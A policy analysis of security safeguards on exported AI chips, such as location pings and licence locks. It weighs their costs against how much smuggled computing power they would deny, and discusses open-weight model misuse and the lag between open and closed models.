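Criminals, terrorists and small hacking teams rarely train large models, but they can use models that others have trained. Anyone can download the weights (learned numbers) of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that a developer can't take such a model back after releasing it. Users can also remove its safety training, and a group that wants to misuse it needs only enough computing power to run it.

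The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score and measures how long open models take to match closed ones. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on that score, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025, when the estimate was about three months.

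Other tests find longer lags. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on those whose questions are secret. The secret ones are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on the questions.

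A fair range for the lag between closed and open models is therefore about four to ten months. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the same lag applied to them, a model of similar ability would become available for anyone to download between August 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

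These models are also cheap to run. One of AISI's longest hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, working from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It also includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models from a year or less earlier.

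The most direct evidence on chips comes from a RAND study. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size a model needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It then simulated the computing power needed to carry out past campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images with small AI models. Nearly all would run on consumer-grade hardware. Puri concedes that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign. The study also doesn't cover biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, for which a group might want a much larger model.

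Tightening chip rules to catch this kind of misuse would mostly hurt legitimate users. Puri also measured the computing power needed for ordinary business and academic work, such as detecting spam, transcribing customers' calls and predicting protein structures. Each task needed more than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop the ordinary work first.

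The "wrong target" objection is therefore mostly right about small groups. A lock on data-centre chips doesn't affect a laptop.

### How few chips a follower needs

A lock might still help against misuse by slowing the companies that make open models, many of which are Chinese. AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and open ones as time to prepare, because defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. If a lock and the limits on renting lengthened that lag from six months to nine, defenders would have 50% more time.

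Those companies don't need many chips to train a model, though. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of how many calculations it took to train four models. The fourth column converts each estimate into the number of H100s that could do the work in 100 days at a third of their top speed.

| Model and developer | Released | Calculations in training | H100s for 100 days | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
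| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7,400 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 176,000 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 23,000 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China; open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2,000 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five months later, with less than a tenth of the training compute. It slightly outscored Grok 4, which took about 86 times as much. Epoch AI calls the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and none of the figures includes the chips needed for separate experiments or for serving users. Kimi K2.5's 2,000 H100s are about 0.1% of the computing power in China, so stopping the smugglers would not prevent a Chinese company from training such a model. It could leave the company with fewer chips for experiments and customers, which might delay its next model.

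Distillation may be one reason that followers need so little computing power. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model can gain much of the stronger one's ability without repeating all the computation that produced it. The answers are ordinary data sent over the internet, so chip safeguards would not detect them. Only the company that runs the stronger model can stop distillation, by watching for suspicious accounts and limiting how much they can ask. Distillation also tends to keep the follower behind, because somebody else has to build the stronger model first.

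People who think small groups are the main danger mostly argue about whether developers should release model weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides. Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach. Papadatos calls that argument overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Chip safeguards play almost no part in either position.

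### Lesser states and rogue firms at the frontier

No lesser state seems close to building a model that matches the best. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Announced projects could change this. Europe 2031 counts 5 gigawatts of data centres planned in the United Arab Emirates. If all of them were built and filled with the mix of chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, they would hold the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, more than any one developer was using then. A lock on those chips would matter if the country's government took control of them.

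A company outside both countries can already gather many chips. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's smuggling study. If their mix matches the one Epoch AI assumes for chips that are unaccounted for, they equal about 300,000 H100e, three times the frontier threshold at the time. Nvidia found equipment containing about 86,000 of the chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for none of the other 50,000 having gone to China. Megaspeed rents out its chips, so the worry is more about who uses them than what the company might build. An expiring licence would give regulators some control over a stock that size.

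A state content to stay behind the frontier needs much less. It can download an open model for free, or train its own on the scale of Kimi K2.5 with about 2,000 H100s. At eight chips to a server and the price EarthMade paid, these would cost about $70 million, and the smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian example ordered more chips than that at once. If the chips were locked and the state had to spend $50 million finding its own way to unlock them, plus $5,000 on each chip, unlocking would add $30,000 a chip and nearly double the bill. That might deter a poor state or a firm, but probably not a rich state that badly wanted its own model, and it would deter nobody who could buy a ready-made way to unlock the chips. The lock would be a bigger obstacle to a state that wanted to match the frontier or run a model on a very large scale, since either would take many more chips.

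Spreading training across several sites could make a large project easier to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training "distributed" when one operator trains a model across several of its own data centres, and "decentralised" when many owners pool their chips over the internet with nobody in overall control. Developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. Both kinds make a training run harder to detect and shut down, and let a developer split it into pieces too small to require reporting. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that such training is feasible but loses efficiency sharply at frontier scale, and lists chip tracking among the countermeasures.

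Belfield discusses limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would stop a buyer from joining smuggled chips into a frontier-sized cluster. Ansari reports doubts about how long such limits will remain useful, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips. The same progress could weaken the November rule on renting, which relies partly on the difficulty of training one model across many small rentals.

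Spreading chips across many sites doesn't get around a licence lock, because each chip needs its own licence wherever it is. The lock could hinder distributed training more than training on an ordinary cluster. If spreading the work out halves its efficiency, the developer has to obtain and unlock twice as many chips to train the same model.

### Which harms a lock would reduce

The grid assumes that new exported AI chips carry a licence lock only a top power can break. "Binds" means the lock directly stops a group from using or selling chips for the harmful purpose. "Helps indirectly" means the lock reduces the group's supply or slows someone the group depends on.

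| Harm | Smugglers, small groups and dishonest firms | Lesser states | China | Leading American developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's military and economic use | Binds those who supply the chips | Helps indirectly, by ending resale from their territory | Helps indirectly, until the state unlocks chips in bulk | Not involved |
| Accidents or abuse of power by leading developers | Not involved | Not involved | Helps indirectly, if its developers depend on smuggled chips | Does nothing; binds if a domestic law applies the lock to them |
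| Misuse of a downloaded model | Does nothing | Does nothing, except against very large-scale use | Helps indirectly, if it delays open models | Does nothing |
| A lesser state or rogue firm building a frontier model | Binds, unless they can buy a break | Binds, unless they can buy a break | Does nothing to stop China from supplying them | Does nothing against distillation of their models |

CNAS makes the case for the first row. It recommends location checks and treats smuggling as a serious threat to American controls on China. Hoefer also wants strong export controls but expects smugglers to get round tracking while honest companies pay for it. They disagree largely about whether a check can be made hard enough to fool, and the lock in the grid rests on the assumption that it can.

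O'Gara and colleagues focus mostly on the second row. They would use the hardware on the leading developers and think reliable monitoring might reduce the need to extend export controls to more countries. Aarne and Petrie would go further and put safety rules into nearly all AI chips. This would also help with the last row, because the rules would still apply to smuggled chips. Belfield and Rahman are also mainly concerned with the last row, and want checks on chips to keep frontier development from spreading. Puri argues that rules for large models leave serious gaps on misuse, and wants governments to develop separate measures for small ones.

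## Setting the gains against the costs

A mandate is a law that requires a safeguard on every exported AI chip above a certain level of performance. Judging a mandate means estimating how much computing power it would keep from forbidden buyers, and what governments, chipmakers and honest customers would pay for it. Location checks are the easiest safeguard to cost because several organisations have put prices on them.

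### Pings or inspectors

CSET compared the cost-effectiveness of the two methods that had met its criteria, pings and physical inspections. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

This is probably because most of a ping network's cost is fixed. Once the landmark servers are running, checking a million chips costs little more than checking a thousand, and the servers can do it every day. Inspection costs rise with every site and every visit. If there are 500 sites abroad and a visit costs $10,000, visiting them all costs $5 million if done once a year and $60 million if done monthly. CSET therefore expects the advantage of pings to grow as companies deploy more chips.

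Even 10 million scenarios cover only the costs and smuggling patterns that the researchers chose to model. Inspections might be cheaper in a small enough market. With 100 sites, yearly visits at $10,000 each would cost $1 million, less than some estimates for a ping network. The comparison also doesn't show that the cheaper method is worth having, since that depends on what officials do when they find a chip missing. CSET recommends pings for routine checks and inspections for following up leads.

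### What a ping mandate would cost to run

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only check would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a higher estimate in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, with under $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. Even the highest of these figures is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion that Supermicro's buyer spent on servers.

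The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would also need ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It leaves out what exporters would spend on the safeguards, because US budget law doesn't count licence conditions as mandates on business. It does cover companies that need no licence but would have to supply information, and puts their costs below $214 million a year, which is a legal threshold, so the true cost could be far lower.

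The table takes the higher published figures and fills the gaps with assumptions.

| Item | Cost in the first year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | $12.5 million | CSIS's upper figure |
| Firmware update | $1 million | CSIS; paid once |
| BIS staff | $2.4 million | Congressional Budget Office |
| Follow-up visits | $10 million | Assumed: 1,000 visits at $10,000 |
| Compliance staff at exporters and cloud companies | $48 million | Assumed: 200 people at $240,000 |
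| Total | About $74 million | |

The two rows with assumed values make up nearly four-fifths of the total. CSIS expects companies to face continuing work on audits, incidents and export paperwork but doesn't estimate its cost, so a reader who thinks 200 people is too few could start by changing that row.

### How much computing power it would deny

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 480,000 H100e into China in 2025, with a 90% interval of 189,000 to 1.29 million. A mandate would have stopped 120,000 H100e if it had prevented a quarter of that smuggling, 240,000 if it had prevented half, and 360,000 if it had prevented three-quarters. Stopping 240,000 would have kept out about 12% of the roughly 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, or 1.2% of the world's stock.

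Some of the buyers would have rented chips or found others. If they replaced half of what they lost, the computing power denied in a year would be:

| Smuggling without a mandate | 25% prevented | 50% prevented | 75% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 189,000 H100e | 24,000 | 47,000 | 71,000 |
| Median: 480,000 H100e | 60,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| High: 1,289,000 H100e | 161,000 | 322,000 | 483,000 |

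The largest figure is about 20 times the smallest. The low row may be the better guide to the next few years, because the halt in H20 sales pushed up smuggling in 2025 and investigators have since broken up several large operations.

The share of smuggling prevented is the hardest number to estimate. It helps to treat it as the product of three shares: the smuggled chips that carry the check, those among them that the check flags, and the flags that investigators act on in time to stop further sales. If these are 80%, 70% and 45%, the mandate prevents 25% of smuggling. Preventing half takes something like 90%, 80% and 70%. Preventing three-quarters takes about 95%, 90% and 88%, which seems out of reach because smugglers can leave the check unanswered.

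The first share should rise quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips sold before a mandate would make up only 9% of the total two years later, compared with about 15% at the slower recent rate. The third share depends on staffing, and the outlook there is discouraging. The Congressional Budget Office expects "very few additional people and entities" to face penalties under the bill. That forecast is about fines, but it doesn't suggest many new cases.

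In the middle case, where 50% of smuggling is prevented and half of that is replaced, a mandate costing $74 million a year denies China 120,000 H100e at about $620 each. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100e. Nobody knows what keeping a chip out of China is worth to the United States, but if it were worth even a tenth of the Supermicro price, the mandate would need to deny about 42,000 H100e a year to cover its running costs. If half of what is prevented is still replaced, that means preventing 17% of smuggling at the median level, or 44% at the low level.

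### Buyers who might go elsewhere

The mandate's running costs are so small relative to the value of the chips that a modest loss of customers could outweigh them. Nvidia's sovereign AI customers, the government-backed projects outside the United States, bought at most 1.5 million H100 equivalents in 2025, worth about $27 billion at $17,700 each. Losing 0.3% of those sales would reduce revenue by as much as the whole mandate costs to run, and losing 5% would reduce it by $1.3 billion.

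CSIS thinks the danger is real. It expects suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to present themselves as more neutral, and it compares chip safeguards with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the plane, partly because its software gives Washington some control over it. These countries also worried about rising costs and wanted more independence, so the example doesn't show how much the software mattered.

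The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, makes a narrower argument in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. It accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but says a government mandate would give the impression that US control over American AI is deepening and would push customers away.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that checks would increase exports. If Washington can't tell where chips go, it must either refuse sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, and refusals drive buyers away too. In one version of the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Representative Huizenga (2026) proposed that the Commerce Department report on whether it could relax export rules for countries whose chips carry the safeguards. For a data centre in Malaysia waiting months for a licence, a location check could be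 worth accepting in exchange for faster approval.

Buyers also have few alternatives at present. IFP estimated China's output of AI chips at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. Huawei has too few chips for its customers in China, and every chip it sold abroad would leave one fewer for them. Nvidia loses little from a refused chip if it can sell it to somebody else. The risk is more serious over a decade, because a government that starts a chip programme now out of distrust of American chips won't stop when the law changes.

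Nvidia's rule of 30 November requires neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring software. If those customers stay, a ping mandate probably won't drive many away either. Their reaction wouldn't settle the trade group's point, though, because the rule comes from a supplier, not Washington.

### Back doors and surveillance

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, citing claims by American experts that the chips could track their users or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied it, and its public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CSIS takes the episode as a warning about built-in safeguards, but it also shows that a government can suspect a foreign chip even without a mandate for such safeguards.

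The CAIS Action Fund answers that the ping software would not be a back door, because it would be open and under the owner's control rather than hidden. The software could not read what a chip was computing or slow the chip down. This should reassure honest buyers, but an owner could also leave the software off, which is one reason a smuggled chip may not reply.

CSIS also compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read private messages. Foreign firms advertised alternatives, and Washington dropped the idea. The CAIS Action Fund points out that pings need no new hardware, can't read data and wouldn't rely on secret algorithms. Those differences make the comparison weak for pings. It fits a licence lock better, because a robust lock needs new hardware and gives someone other than the owner power over the chip.

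Like the committee's version, Huizenga's text doesn't require a kill switch. It also doesn't require hardware changes for location checks, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Buyers might still reasonably wonder whether a later law, such as the one Representative Foster plans, would require locks.

On surveillance, the CAIS Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Huizenga's text goes further, letting the department check the location of exported chips itself and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Rehman, who found a similar optional record in the committee's version, wants to make it compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The record would also show where other countries' AI computing power is. Allies may not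 want Washington to have that information, and it would be a target for theft.

A lock adds the risk that Washington will shut down a foreign data centre in a dispute, and an accidental shutdown would be expensive. A $30,000 chip that lasts three years costs its owner about $27 a day, so a licensing fault that stopped a million chips would waste $27 million a day in hardware alone. Within three days, the loss would exceed the yearly running cost of a ping mandate.

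### False confidence

Hoefer warned in 2025 that the Act "risks doing more harm than good". It could, for example, make officials less vigilant. CSIS expects the checks to be inconsistent at best and misleading at worst, partly because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so many legitimately held chips would not respond.

Suppose a mandate prevents half of all smuggling and officials then approve more exports to risky places because they believe the chips are under watch. If smugglers' attempts rise from 480,000 to 720,000 H100e, 360,000 get through, and the gain falls from 240,000 to 120,000. If attempts double, the gain disappears. In general:

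growth in attempts that cancels the gain = p ÷ (1 − p)

Let p be the share of smuggling that the mandate prevents. A one-third rise in attempts cancels the gain if p is 25%, whereas attempts would have to quadruple if p is 75%. So the weaker the check, the less Washington can loosen licences in return without losing the gain. This is a problem for offering buyers faster approval in exchange for checks, because the exchange makes most sense for buyers who were unlikely to smuggle in the first place.

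### How long it takes

In 2024 CNAS estimated that secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. That still looks reasonable for locks and enclosures. CSIS estimates that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years from concept to validation. The CNAS estimate is out of date for software checks, since Avellar and Grunewald count pings among the methods that officials could introduce in about a year, and Nvidia has already begun introducing such checks.

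Requiring stronger safeguards by law may take longer than engineering them. Rehman notes that the first deadline has moved from 180 days after enactment to a year. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger safeguards, and two more to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. In the middle case, each year of delay lets through 120,000 H100e that buyers couldn't have replaced.

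Delay also reduces the benefit of a lock. If Chinese memory makers solve their problems by 2030, buyers might replace three-quarters of the blocked chips instead of half, and the middle case would fall from 120,000 H100e a year to 60,000.

A lock would also cost more than a ping to develop. CSIS says designing a leading AI chip in one recent manufacturing generation costs more than $500 million, and projects over $700 million for the next. If security work added 10% to that $700 million, it would cost $70 million per design, or $70 per chip if a million were made.

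Lost performance could matter more. Petrie's off-switch would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. If it also cut performance by 0.5% on every chip Nvidia sold in 2025 (at most 9.75 million H100e), buyers would lose up to 49,000 H100e, about two-fifths of what smugglers' customers would be denied in the middle case. If a guard processor slowed every chip by 2%, buyers would lose up to 195,000 H100e, more than smugglers' customers would be denied in that case. Restricting the lock to exported chips would reduce the loss a good deal, but the lock could then not be used at home.

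### The same money spent on investigators

CSIS would rather strengthen BIS than put safeguards on chips. It recommends more investigators, attachés in the countries smugglers ship through, better analysis of trade data and joint investigations with foreign customs. At the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 per person, $74 million would pay for about 308 people. It would add 16% to the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million would not fully close the agency's resource gap.

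The Supermicro case gives a rough idea of what those people would have to achieve. Epoch AI puts the alleged diversion at about 141,000 H100e over 2024 and 2025, or some 70,000 a year. To match a mandate that prevents half of the median smuggling estimate, investigators would have to shut down rings that would otherwise have moved 240,000 H100e that year, more than three times the alleged yearly volume in the Supermicro case. Only one other case on Epoch AI's list comes close in size. But if smuggling is at the low estimate and a mandate prevents only a quarter of it, the mandate stops 47,000 H100e before substitution. Investigators would stop more than that by closing one ring of Supermicro's size at the start of a year.

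Ordinary enforcement found the known cases through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas checks. It was slow, but according to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors announced the charges. A hold stops further shipments, and enforcement can do little more once the earlier chips are in China.

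Better paperwork could be cheaper still. CNAS (2025) suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, and that chip companies check their customers much more carefully and require distributors to do the same. A smuggler's front company would lie in its notices, but a ping system needs notices anyway to keep its list of approved sites up to date.

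The choice between checks and investigators therefore depends on whether BIS is shorter of leads or of people to follow them. Ten new employees could not look closely at tens of thousands of chips that don't respond to pings while also writing the rules and processing licences. If BIS already has more tips than it can pursue, the first $20 million or so should go to investigators. If its investigators are short of good leads, a ping network could provide some cheaply. Avellar and Grunewald propose having private auditors accredited by BIS do part of the work, which would help with either shortage, though no accreditation system exists yet.

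### Which assumptions decide the result

The next table starts from the middle case, in which the safeguards deny 120,000 H100e at a cost of $620 each, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | H100e denied in a year | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling at the low or high estimate | 47,000 or 322,000 | $1,560 or $230 |
| Mandate prevents 25% or 75% | 60,000 or 180,000 | $1,230 or $410 |
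| Buyers replace 75% or 25% of what they lose | 60,000 or 180,000 | $1,230 or $410 |
| Visits and compliance cost twice as much | 120,000 | $1,100 |
| Nvidia loses 1% of sovereign AI sales | 120,000 | $2,800 |
| Nvidia loses 5% of sovereign AI sales | 120,000 | $11,700 |

The last two rows overstate the cost by counting all lost revenue, since Nvidia would save the expense of making the chips or sell them elsewhere. Even so, the cost depends far more on how foreign buyers react than on what the government or the chipmakers would spend running the checks. The benefit depends most on the amount of smuggling, which Congress can't choose.

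Supporters and critics of a ping mandate mostly disagree about these few numbers. The CAIS Action Fund assumes a lot of smuggling, honest buyers who stay and officials who follow up, which would make the mandate cheap. CSIS assumes that smugglers will fool the checks and buyers will resent having them, in which case even $74 million buys very little. The evidence favours the first view on running costs and on buyers in the short run, but it doesn't yet favour either view on how much smuggling the checks would prevent.

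### What would show that a mandate isn't paying

Some of the missing evidence would appear once a mandate was running. The clearest outside measure is the $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records across 2024 and 2025. If the gap stayed near $1.6 billion a year after the checks began, the checks would be doing little to stop smuggling on that route. If it shrank while a similar gap opened between China and another country, smugglers would have switched routes.

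Prices in China would help too. In two cases where Epoch AI lists both the smuggled price and the manufacturer's price, the smuggled chips sold for about 1.3 and 2 times as much. If the mandate made chips harder to smuggle, they should sell for more. If the premium didn't change, the mandate probably hadn't reduced supply by much, unless buyers had found other chips at the same time.

BIS could also publish how many silent or misplaced chips the checks flagged, how many of those an inspector visited, and how many turned out to be smuggled. In the earlier example of a million exported chips, about 29% of the silent ones had gone to smugglers. If a much smaller share of visits found smuggling, the checks would mostly be bothering honest customers. A long backlog of unvisited chips would mean the money should go to investigators instead.

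Huizenga's text would require the department to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year, which should show whether buyers were leaving. The department could waive the requirements only if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with the foreign competition. Those conditions would be hard to meet, so a mandate that drove customers away slowly might last for years. Within two years of enactment, the department would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the stronger safeguards at scale. If that cost per chip were less than smugglers earn by selling one, there would be little reason to require those safeguards.
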